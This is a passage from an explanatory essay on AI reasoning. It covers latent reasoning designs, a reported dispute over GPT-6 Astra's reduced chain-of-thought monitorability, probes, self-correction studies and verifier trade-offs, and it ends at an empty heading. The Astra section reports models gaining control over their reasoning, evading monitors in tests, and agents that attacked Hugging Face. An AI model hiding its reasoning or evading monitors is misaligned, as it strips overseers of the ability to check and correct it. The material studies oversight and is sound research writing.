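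Some researchers have looked for the components that determine whether a model follows a document or its memory when the two conflict, hoping to adjust them directly. They found attention heads that seemed to make the model rely on the document and others that seemed to make it rely on memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which the heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably make a model follow its sources.

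## The view that reasoning should run inside the network

A model that looks up facts or calls a proof checker reasons in words, which an outside program can compare with a document or a formula. Some researchers think words are a poor medium for the reasoning itself. They favor latent reasoning, in which the network passes its internal results back through its own layers and produces text only when there is something to report.

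The case for reasoning inside the network starts with the information lost when the model writes a token. At the end of a forward pass, the model has a vector of several thousand numbers at the last position, and software replaces it with a single token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 65,000 bits. The actual gap is smaller, since much of the vector is probably redundant. But if two next steps look equally promising, the model also has to choose one to write, whereas a vector can represent both.

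Writing out reasoning is also slow because every token requires a full pass through the network, including the many that only make a sentence grammatical. Even the blog Astral Codex Ten, which raises concerns about latent reasoning, describes reasoning through text as a long-acknowledged bottleneck.

These figures overstate the loss, because later passes can still read earlier internal vectors. But in a standard transformer, a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a token. Two designs add another route.

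### Feeding the last vector back

Hao and colleagues (2024) built the first of them, Coconut, and described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut skips the token and uses the last vector, h, as the next input:

- ordinary model: next input = vector of the token chosen from h
- Coconut: next input = h

The model reads the question as usual, and a marker then switches it to latent mode. For a fixed number of passes, the final vector at each position becomes the input at the next. A second marker switches the model back to writing, and it produces any remaining reasoning and the answer.

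Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages, starting with ordinary written chains, then replacing the first step of each chain with latent passes, then the first two steps, and so on. The training objective covered only the remaining words, so nothing specified what the vectors should contain. Training could still improve the vectors because they can be adjusted gradually, unlike a choice between tokens, and a small change in a vector slightly changes the probability of the later words.

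The results, all with the small model GPT-2, were mixed. On GSM8K, Coconut got about 34% right, compared with 43% for written steps and 17% for answering directly. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with many false trails, it got 97%, compared with 78% for written steps. This fits the idea that a vector can represent several possibilities at once, which helps most when early choices are easy to get wrong. However, when the researchers skipped the staged replacement of written steps with latent ones, Coconut did no better on GSM8K than a model that answered directly.

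### Recurrent depth

The second design, recurrent depth, loops within a single position. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided the network into three blocks. The first, P, turns the text into vectors. The second, R, runs repeatedly. The third, C, turns the result into a prediction:

e = P(text),  s₀ = random numbers,  sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁),  prediction = C(sₖ)

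The middle block receives the encoded text *e* again on every loop, so the question remains available throughout. The number of loops, *k*, varied at random during training, so a user can choose the number after training. The first and last blocks had two layers each and the middle block had four. With 32 loops, the data pass through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight. Adding loops kept improving results on harder problems after performance on easy ones had levelled off.

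Unlike Coconut, this model learns from ordinary text and doesn't need written chains of thought to start from. It still outputs a token after each set of loops, so it can also use a chain of thought.

### What looping adds in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied what looped transformers of this kind can solve if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length. For a 1,024-token input, that means ten loops.

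The cups from the introduction show why so few layers can be enough. Any two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement. In the first round, the network can combine neighbouring swaps in parallel, turning 1,024 swaps into 512 rearrangements. The next round leaves 256, and after ten rounds a single rearrangement gives the position of every cup. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with a repeated block of eight layers and nine final layers can use this method to solve any problem that a finite automaton can solve. For 1,024 tokens, it needs 8 × 10 + 9 = 89 layers. If the layers can differ between rounds, 45 are enough.

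The same doubling trick determines whether a route connects two points in a network. The first round finds all routes of up to two links, the second finds all routes of up to four, and so on.

Written steps are less efficient on these problems. If theorists are right about TC⁰, ten written steps are too few to solve either problem, but about a thousand are enough for the cups problem. Making the network wider does not help either, unless the width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

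To achieve these savings on the route problem, the construction adds n³ blank tokens to the input for a network of *n* points, or about a billion for 1,024 points. If a standard conjecture is correct, a logarithmic number of loops also cannot solve the hardest problems in P, such as deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules contradicts itself. A long enough chain of thought can solve all of these problems, so a few loops cannot replace written steps in general.

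To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track five objects through up to 1,024 rearrangements. They measured how far into the sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, between the 4 and 8 that the theory gives for its two constructions. Doubling the model's width extended the length by only about seven tokens. These models had no loops, so the experiment supports the claim about depth but doesn't show whether looped models learn as well. Merrill and Sabharwal say it remains to be explored whether looping beats chains of thought in practice.

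### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Until September 2026, researchers studied latent reasoning mostly in small models. Shortly before OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. Kahn's (2026) *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* reported that the technique was recurrent depth, which OpenAI used for part of the network.

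Reasoning inside the network is attractive because a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

OpenAI's researchers objected more to the alarm than to the report. They replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, thereby conceding that the model does some looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised to share more about the architecture later. He also gave the most specific public figure, writing that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

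Astral Codex Ten explains the reply with a four-layer network. If the data go through layers 2 and 3 three times, they pass through eight layers, as they would in an eight-layer network without loops. The important quantity for someone reading the chain of thought is how much computation can happen between written tokens, and developers have been increasing that for years by adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's definitions support the comparison, since a looped transformer with a fixed number of loops is an ordinary transformer in which some layers are identical.

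The reply is sound but incomplete, because doubling the depth can matter a great deal. In the shallower of Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, 32 layers can track the state of an automaton over about 107 tokens, and 64 layers can do so over about 27,000. These figures apply to one kind of problem and an idealised network, so they do not predict what Astra can do. They do show that twice the depth may allow far more than twice the reasoning without written steps.

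Evidence about Astra's behaviour supports the same conclusion. In the system card, the safety report published with a model, OpenAI wrote that Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted by Understanding AI. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the observer can see. OpenAI also described Astra as "significantly more able" to control its chain of thought. In an independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without written steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. With that ratio, Astra would solve about half the tasks if Fable solved 10%, and about 90% if Fable solved half.

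None of this shows how much of the change comes from the loops. Astra is also more capable than its predecessors, and more capable models may need to write less even without loops.

Some critics objected to Astra itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. But several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If a leading company gains from looping its model's layers a little, competitors are likely to copy the method and extend it, until models do most of their reasoning where people can't read it.

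This argument depends on whether more looping would be worthwhile. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why it might not be. A repeated layer applies the same knowledge again, while a new layer has room to store more. Models also learn to reason from human-written text, which contains no examples of reasoning in vectors. Coconut's dependence on written chains is consistent with the second reason. Both reasons describe current technology, which further research could change, so they answer the worry about precedent only for now.

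The critics can also appeal to an earlier commitment. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which Pachocki co-wrote, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had also co-written the paper, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to keep reasoning readable and believe that this led to their dismissal. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals.

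### Reasoning without written steps

Pachocki predicted that monitoring would get harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. On 10 November 2026, he and others published a study of those reasons, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* It examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models affect monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, it covers changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

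The team used two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, since a model that does not need to write its steps may leave them out. The second is how much a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought.

| Factor | Measure that can rise with it |
|---|---|
| Better next-token prediction after pretraining | Ability without written steps |
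| Some changes to the architecture | Ability without written steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Control over the chain |
| Text written by models | Control over the chain |

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that together they indicate that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. In the dispute over Astra, this evidence supports both Pachocki's claim that pretraining alone makes the problem worse and the critics' claim that architecture can add to it.

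The pretraining result is more troubling because developers cannot avoid it by giving up loops. The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, a measure of prediction that falls when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

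draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written steps, and asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. The correlation is hard to interpret, though. A model that predicts text better tends to be better at nearly everything, including reasoning in writing. Monitoring suffers only if the tasks that people most need to monitor come within reach of the unwritten kind.

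A model that can reason silently will not necessarily use that ability to hide anything. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors. However, thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's successor was better than Astra at evading monitors in some tests.

OpenAI's earlier study *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) suggests that developers can choose to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Researchers pretrained a family of models with amounts of computation that differed by a factor of up to about a hundred, then trained each one by reinforcement learning on the same problems. A small model that wrote a long chain could often match a larger one that wrote a short chain, and at equal ability the small model's reasoning was easier to monitor. The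 small model needed more computation to produce its answers, which the researchers call a monitorability tax. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The same study found that reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two large training runs. This is compatible with the 2026 finding, because being able to control a chain is different from making it less informative. However, the researchers had warned that larger runs might have a worse effect.

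Training may also repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards chains for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose chains earlier training had made less revealing. The reward can encourage a model to write down more of what matters to its answer, but it cannot guarantee that the network does no other reasoning in its layers.

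According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki now proposes that developers agree not to exceed certain levels, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He gives the example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

### What can still be checked

Latent reasoning still allows any check on the final result. The reward that trained R1-Zero depends on the answer and the format, so it would work just as well if the steps were vectors. Lean could still check a finished proof, and a test suite could still run finished code. A network could search for a proof without writing out the search, but it would still have to write every inference in the final proof.

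Methods that check individual steps cannot work when the reasoning is not written out. VeriCoT needs a sentence to translate into a formula, and REVEAL's annotators could not have compared an unwritten population figure with Wikipedia. If a latent reasoner answers that Natalia sold 72 clips, nobody can tell whether it took half of 48 or used 36 for each month. A misreading of "only if" also cannot be detected unless it produces a visibly wrong answer.

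A check that only measures success could still work if reasoning ran inside the network. Math-Shepherd's program labels a step by having a model continue from it. The program does not read the step, so in principle it could have the model continue from a vector instead of text. This would estimate the chance of success from that point, but would not show whether the reasoning so far was valid.

Losing the intermediate checks wastes more computation as the reasoning gets longer. Assume that each step has an independent 98% chance of being right and that the verifier is sound. If the verifier can check only the final answer, a 20-step problem takes about one and a half attempts on average. An attempt at a 200-step problem succeeds less than 2% of the time, so the model needs about 57 attempts on average, or some 11,400 steps. If the verifier can check every step, the model redraws only the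 faulty ones and needs about 204 steps.

Moving reasoning inside the network affects retrieval less directly. Search queries still leave the network as text and the passages come back as text. An observer can therefore see what the model looked up, but not whether it then reasoned from those passages or from memory, which is already hard to determine when the reasoning is written.

### Reading the internal states instead

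If the steps exist only as vectors, one option is to try to read the vectors. Hao and colleagues did this with Coconut by converting its latent steps into tokens, as if the model had been about to write. In one problem, a man runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The first latent step gave high probability to both 180 (3 × 60) and 9 (3 × 3), either of which a person might calculate first. This suggests that the vector held two lines of reasoning at once, and that a simple tool can sometimes recover them.

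It is a favourable case because each intermediate result is a number that the model can write as a token. No single token expresses a step such as "the second witness has a motive to lie", so the same tool might return several loosely related words. Venhoff and colleagues sorted reasoning steps by their internal activations and could recognise operations such as backtracking. But they started from written sentences, and knowing that a model is backtracking doesn't reveal which claim it has dropped.

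Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one chosen property from the internal vectors. Bakker and Anwar report that their training made both probes and readers of the chain better at predicting unsafe responses. A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict, so it can flag a problem without producing a statement that anyone could look up.

*Understanding AI* judges that research on the internal workings of networks has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising models. In 2025, OpenAI treated such methods as a complement to reading chains of thought, and suggested comparing the two on the same tests.

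To check a vector against a source or a proof, someone would have to translate it into a definite claim, since detecting a topic or a warning sign would not be enough. That translation could be wrong, just as a sentence can be mistranslated into a formula. A person can compare a formula with the original sentence but cannot read a vector, so the vector's translation can only be tested indirectly, for instance by altering the vector and observing whether the answer changes as the translation predicts.

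## Can a model find errors in its own reasoning?

When nobody can read a model's reasoning or test it from outside, only the model itself can check it. Researchers who want to train models to check their own work expect a good model to catch most of its mistakes, while those who prefer an external checker expect it to miss them for the same reasons it made them. Both sides can point to experiments, but much of the disagreement comes from comparing models from different years with different training.

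### When judging is easier than producing

A model can improve its own work only if it judges solutions better than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this difference the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses an easily measured version, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and a verifier picks one. The gap is positive if the picked answers are right more often than single attempts.

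Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem on any attempt and writes four answers. Picking one at random is right 40% of the time. The gap is how much a verifier's picks improve on that, so a verifier that is right 55% of the time has a gap of 15 points. A perfect verifier is right whenever at least one of the four answers is, which happens 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, of the time. But a positive gap doesn't always mean that the model can judge its answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* finds a positive gap on three of its datasets with majority voting, in which a program counts the answers and nothing examines them.

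Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, as Sudoku shows. To check a completed grid, you only need to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. To fill in the grid, you have to search, often through many dead ends. Such problems belong to the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, and most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP have no quick method of solution. How easy checking is also depends on the claim. A correct colouring is enough to confirm that a map needs no more than three colours, but there is no known quick general way to confirm that a map needs more than three.

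The advantage mostly disappears for an obscure fact. If a model writes that a minor composer was born in Graz, the sentence has no parts to test against each other. Checking it requires the correct birthplace, and a model that had learned the birthplace would probably have written it in the first place. The model's probabilities may indicate uncertainty, which is a useful warning, but they don't supply the right town.

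### Early tests of self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. With no outside feedback, the models had to decide whether to keep their answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

| Model | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
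|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions, so each question is worth half a percentage point. Chance could easily explain why GPT-4-Turbo finished with three fewer correct answers, but not why Llama 2 finished with 51 fewer. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

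Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of them to the use of recorded answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With the recorded answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without them, it fell to 38.1% after one revision. The rise requires hardly any skill, because each question has five options. With the same help, a model that guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried would correct half of its wrong answers in two rounds and reach about 88%.

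Other gains came from poor initial instructions. In one writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 44% to 67%, apparently because the revision request described the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on problems whose solutions a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. Blocksworld is a planning task about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, it tried again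 with the criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a sound verifier judged the solutions instead and reported the first error.

| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as judge | Solved with a sound verifier | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
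| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted few wrong solutions, but only because it rejected nearly everything. Its judgements were right 72.4% of the time, while rejecting every solution would have been right 76.4% of the time. The self-criticism loop therefore discarded good colourings and ended with worse ones. The exception was Blocksworld, where GPT-4 could tell good plans from bad ones fairly well and its self-criticism helped.

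These results also bear on the argument from Sudoku. An algorithm can easily check a colouring by examining every connection, but GPT-4 invented connections and missed real conflicts. Stechly and colleagues suggest that such a model approximately retrieves answers instead of computing them. If so, a check being short would not make it easier for the model.

They found that the content of the criticism mattered little. Most of the gains remained when GPT-4 received only the original question again until a sound verifier accepted an answer. On graph colouring, it solved 40% of problems with 15 such attempts. Their Blocksworld figures do not fit this conclusion well, since GPT-4 solved 60% when told only that a plan was wrong and 87% when told where the first error was. They recommend having sound outside verifiers judge the answers, as in LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati had helped to propose.

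### Training a model to revise

Both experiments used models that nobody had trained to revise their own answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to do this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve problems from the MATH benchmark, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. Before the self-correction training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

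The simplest remedy is to collect successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. When Kumar and colleagues did this, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones (19.6%). Pairing wrong solutions with right ones worked slightly better, and accuracy rose 1.8 points from the first attempt to the second. But when they added examples in which a right answer stays right, the second attempt never corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

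The paper identifies two causes. The model learned to make a good first attempt and then change almost nothing. It also learned to correct the mistakes in its training examples, which came from an earlier version of the model, but became worse at correcting the mistakes it now made.

The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts instead of fixed examples. During training, a program checks the answers against an answer key, which the finished model doesn't have. In the first stage, training improves the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first close to the original model's output. This prevents training from improving only the first attempt. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, with a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

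In one example, the model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but then gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

Before training, the model's second attempt was 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first. After training, it was 4.4 points more accurate. The share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The net gain implies that the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to about 5.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving right answers alone. This is still better judgement, and it is the ability that Huang and colleagues had found missing. The figures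 may understate the model's progress in correcting errors if better first attempts left fewer errors to correct.

### Revision within the first attempt

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct itself does not give the right answer at once. Reasoning models such as R1-Zero now correct themselves during the first attempt, before they answer. Asking such a model for a second attempt tests only whether it can find the errors that its earlier checking missed, so a small gain from the second attempt would no longer show that the model is bad at self-correction.

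The evidence on reasoning models is encouraging but mostly indirect. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned at length kept their accuracy even when the record of earlier turns was full of planted errors. DeepSeekMath-V2 usually identified the real flaws in its own failed proofs. These results count against the general claim that models cannot find their own errors. However, they do not measure what share of its own wrong steps a reasoning model catches, because a right answer may come from a successful correction or from a chain that had no errors.

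### Shared blind spots

The reliability of a chain depends on how well the checker catches the particular errors that the reasoner makes. In the 20-step example from the introduction, a checker that caught 80% of the wrong steps raised the chance of a fully correct chain from 67% to about 92%. If the checker instead tends to miss the same errors that the reasoner makes, it might catch only 20% of the wrong steps. Each draw is still right with probability 0.98, but the probability that a draw is wrong and passes the check is now 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. An accepted step is therefore right with probability 0.98 / 0.996, or about 0.984, and the whole chain is right only about 72% of the time.

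The same checker might well catch 80% of the errors in someone else's work. A checker's errors are correlated with the reasoner's when it tends to fail on the same steps. A model that misreads "only if" as "if" when it writes down the archive's rule will probably misread it again when it checks the rule.

Repeated checks, such as DeepSeekMath-V2's 64 critiques of each proof, also help less when they are correlated. If each check had an independent 20% chance of detecting each wrong step and never rejected a right one, ten checks would raise the chance that the chain is correct from 72% to about 96%. If every check detected the same 20% of errors, the chance would stay at 72%. A single round of checking cannot distinguish the two cases.

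In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare records of AI agents attempting tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In each pair, one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed, and a judgement counted as right if the successful one got the higher score. A single evaluation was right for 74.7% of the pairs, and an average of 16 evaluations was right for 77.4%. If every evaluation had an independent 74.7% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of 16 would be right about 98% of the time. Averaging helped far less than that because the model repeated nearly all of its errors across evaluations.

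Kwok and colleagues also improved the scoring. A language model acting as a judge normally writes a single score, and on Terminal-Bench this produced ties in 27% of comparisons. Their method instead takes the average of all the scores on a 20-point scale, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model puts 60% on a score of 15 and 40% on 10, the result is 13. Finer scoring raised the share of correct judgements from 73.1% to 77.5%, and combining three criteria gave 78.3%. All of these changes make better use of what the model can already detect, which may be why they levelled off at about the same point.

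Using this verifier to choose among several attempts solved 86.5% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench. A perfect verifier choosing from all the attempts on the public leaderboard would solve 98.9%. The difference suggests that agents often produce a good solution that a model-based verifier fails to select, though it does not measure the verifier's errors exactly, because the two figures may involve different sets of attempts.

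A model's errors in solving problems appear to be less correlated than its errors in judging answers, at least on easy problems. Huang and colleagues found that voting among nine GPT-3.5 answers cut the error rate on GSM8K from 23.3% to 11.8%. Voting helps only if wrong answers differ from one another, so roughly half of the errors were ones that most other attempts did not share. Debate among three copies of the model was less accurate than voting when each method used nine responses in total, at 83.0% compared with 88.2%.

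These figures measure how often a model repeats its own errors, either as a judge or as a solver. Neither experiment compares how well a model checks its own steps with how well another model checks them. That comparison would measure shared blind spots directly.

### Signs of error inside the network

A model might fail to report an error even though its internal vectors look different when it makes one. Probes trained on those vectors can test for such a difference. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal et al., 2025) reports that, before a model finishes writing a chain of thought, its vectors already contain information about whether the chain will succeed.

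Detecting which step is wrong appears to be harder. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested two ordinary probes on single steps written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without special training in long reasoning. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 50%, and the probes scored between 53% and 56%.

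Their own method, circuit-based reasoning verification or CRV, examines how the network computed the step. It has four stages.

1. The researchers replace the feed-forward part of each layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates it but activates only a few features at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as multiplication.
2. For each reasoning step, a program works backwards from the output and draws a graph of which features influenced which.
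3. The program summarises the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they acted and how densely they were connected.
4. A classifier trained on labelled steps uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

| Task | Better of the two probes | Best earlier method of any kind | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 53.6% | 58.8% | 75.9% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 54.4% | 76.5% | 92.5% |
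| GSM8K | 56.0% | 62.6% | 70.2% |

These AUROC figures show that errors leave traces in the network that simpler methods miss, but CRV is not yet a usable checker. When it caught 95% of the wrong steps, it also flagged 37% of the right ones in arithmetic and 80% on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues say it also needs too much computation for practical use.

The traces also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57% on GSM8K, although one trained on all three tasks did about as well there as one trained on GSM8K alone. Using CRV on legal reasoning would therefore first require many reliably labeled legal reasoning steps, which are scarce.

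In one case, the researchers used the graph to repair an error. The model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged the step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers switched that feature off and ran the step again, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature helped cause the error, but the researchers present it as a demonstration, not as a general method of repair.

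CRV gives some support to both sides. The information needed to detect an error can be present in the network, so training might teach the model to use it. In these experiments, however, the detector was a separate program trained on outside labels, and the model wrote the wrong steps without flagging them.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A checker can miss a wrong step or reject a right one. Rejecting right steps does little harm as long as the model can try again. In the 20-step example, suppose the checker with the 80% catch rate also rejects a fifth of the right steps. The model redraws more often, but the chance that the whole chain is right falls only from 92% to 90%. If the checker instead misses an extra fifth of the wrong steps, so that it catches 60%, the chance falls to 85%. False rejections did serious damage in Stechly's graph-colouring experiment because GPT-4 rejected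 nearly every right answer and the loop stopped after 15 rounds.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this trade-off mathematically for verifiers that learn from examples. The verifier starts with a set of possible rules for judging steps, one of which is correct. It judges a series of chains, and after each one an expert reveals where the first error was.

If the learner is allowed both to accept wrong steps and to reject correct ones, it can follow the majority of the rules that still match the expert's answers. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so a learner that starts with 1,024 rules makes at most 10 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step can accept a step only if every remaining rule accepts it. Rejecting a correct step may then eliminate only one rule, so in the worst case the learner rejects 1,023 correct steps.

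Letting a learner accept even one or two wrong steps greatly lowers the limit on its total mistakes. Under Balcan and colleagues' bound, a learner that may accept one wrong step makes at most 44 mistakes in total for 1,024 rules, and one that may accept two makes at most 18. Perfect soundness is therefore especially hard for a verifier that has to learn its standard from examples. A proof checker avoids this difficulty because its programmers already know the rules.

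The paper also shows how a good step verifier can strengthen a weak reasoner. A program keeps drawing candidates for the next step until the verifier accepts one, and it answers "I don't know" after too many rejections. Suppose the model always has at least a 10% chance of producing a correct next step. In the worst case, it would complete a 20-step chain correctly about once in 10²⁰ attempts without a verifier, but would need only about 200 draws on average with a perfect one. If the verifier is imperfect, the chance of a wrong chain depends only on how often it misses errors, while rejecting correct steps mostly leads to more "I don't know" answers.

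Like the redrawing in the introduction, this does not help a model that has misunderstood the problem. The result also assumes that an expert labelled the steps during training. The expert is not needed afterwards, which supports the hope of training a checker into a model, but the theorem does not prove that the reasoner's own network can learn the correct rule.

Balcan and colleagues further prove that the choice of chains used to train a verifier can matter. A verifier's false alarm may push the reasoner into a situation that never arises with a perfect verifier. A verifier trained only on a perfect verifier's sessions has no examples of such situations and may accept wrong steps in them. Training on chains that arise from the verifier's own decisions avoids this. Kumar and colleagues ran into a similar problem when their model learned to repair an earlier version's mistakes instead of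 its own.

### When a cheap check is enough

A system can use the model's judgement for easy cases and send the rest to a stronger check. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when to use the stronger check. In their setup, a weak verifier gives each response a score between 0 and 1, and a strong verifier, such as a human expert, gives a dependable verdict but takes more resources. The best policy accepts responses that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to the strong verifier.

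The thresholds depend on the losses assigned to errors and strong checks. Suppose a strong check has a loss of 1, accepting a wrong response has a loss of 10, and rejecting a right one has a loss of 5. If a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right, accepting the response has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. This is less than the loss from a strong check, so the system should accept it. By the same reasoning, it should accept everything above 0.9 and reject everything below 0.2.

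This calculation requires the scores to be calibrated, so that 70% of the responses with a score of 0.7 are right. The scores also need to be sharp, meaning that they are often close to 0 or 1. A verifier that gave every response the model's average accuracy as its score would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

In practice, nobody knows the right thresholds in advance, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust them as the strong verifier returns verdicts. The system also sends the strong verifier a few randomly chosen responses that the weak verifier scored high or low. Without these spot checks, the system would never detect when the weak verifier gave a wrong response a high score or a correct response a low one.

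GPT-4o-mini proposed moves on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, and a DeepSeek model scored them. The system solved 33.6% of the puzzles using the DeepSeek model's scores alone, and 44.2% when a program checked every move against the solution. Relying on the model's judgement alone therefore lowered the solve rate by about ten percentage points, even though Sudoku moves should be easy to judge. Checking every move took 5.32 program checks per puzzle. A mixed policy, which used both the model's scores and the program, solved 43.1% with 2.87 program checks per puzzle.

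On MATH, the weak verifier became less useful as the problems became harder. The chance that it scored a right solution above a wrong one fell from 88% on easy problems to 74% on the hardest. The main change was in right solutions, whose average score fell from 0.90 to 0.64, while the average for wrong solutions fell from 0.33 to 0.26. Scoring right solutions too low requires more strong checks, but it does less harm than accepting wrong ones.

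The method limits the share of wrong responses that the system accepts, averaged over all decisions. If errors are correlated, a system that accepts 5% of wrong responses may accept nearly every response that depends on one particular misreading. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold for each kind of problem separately, because the policy uses only the score.

### An experiment that could settle the question

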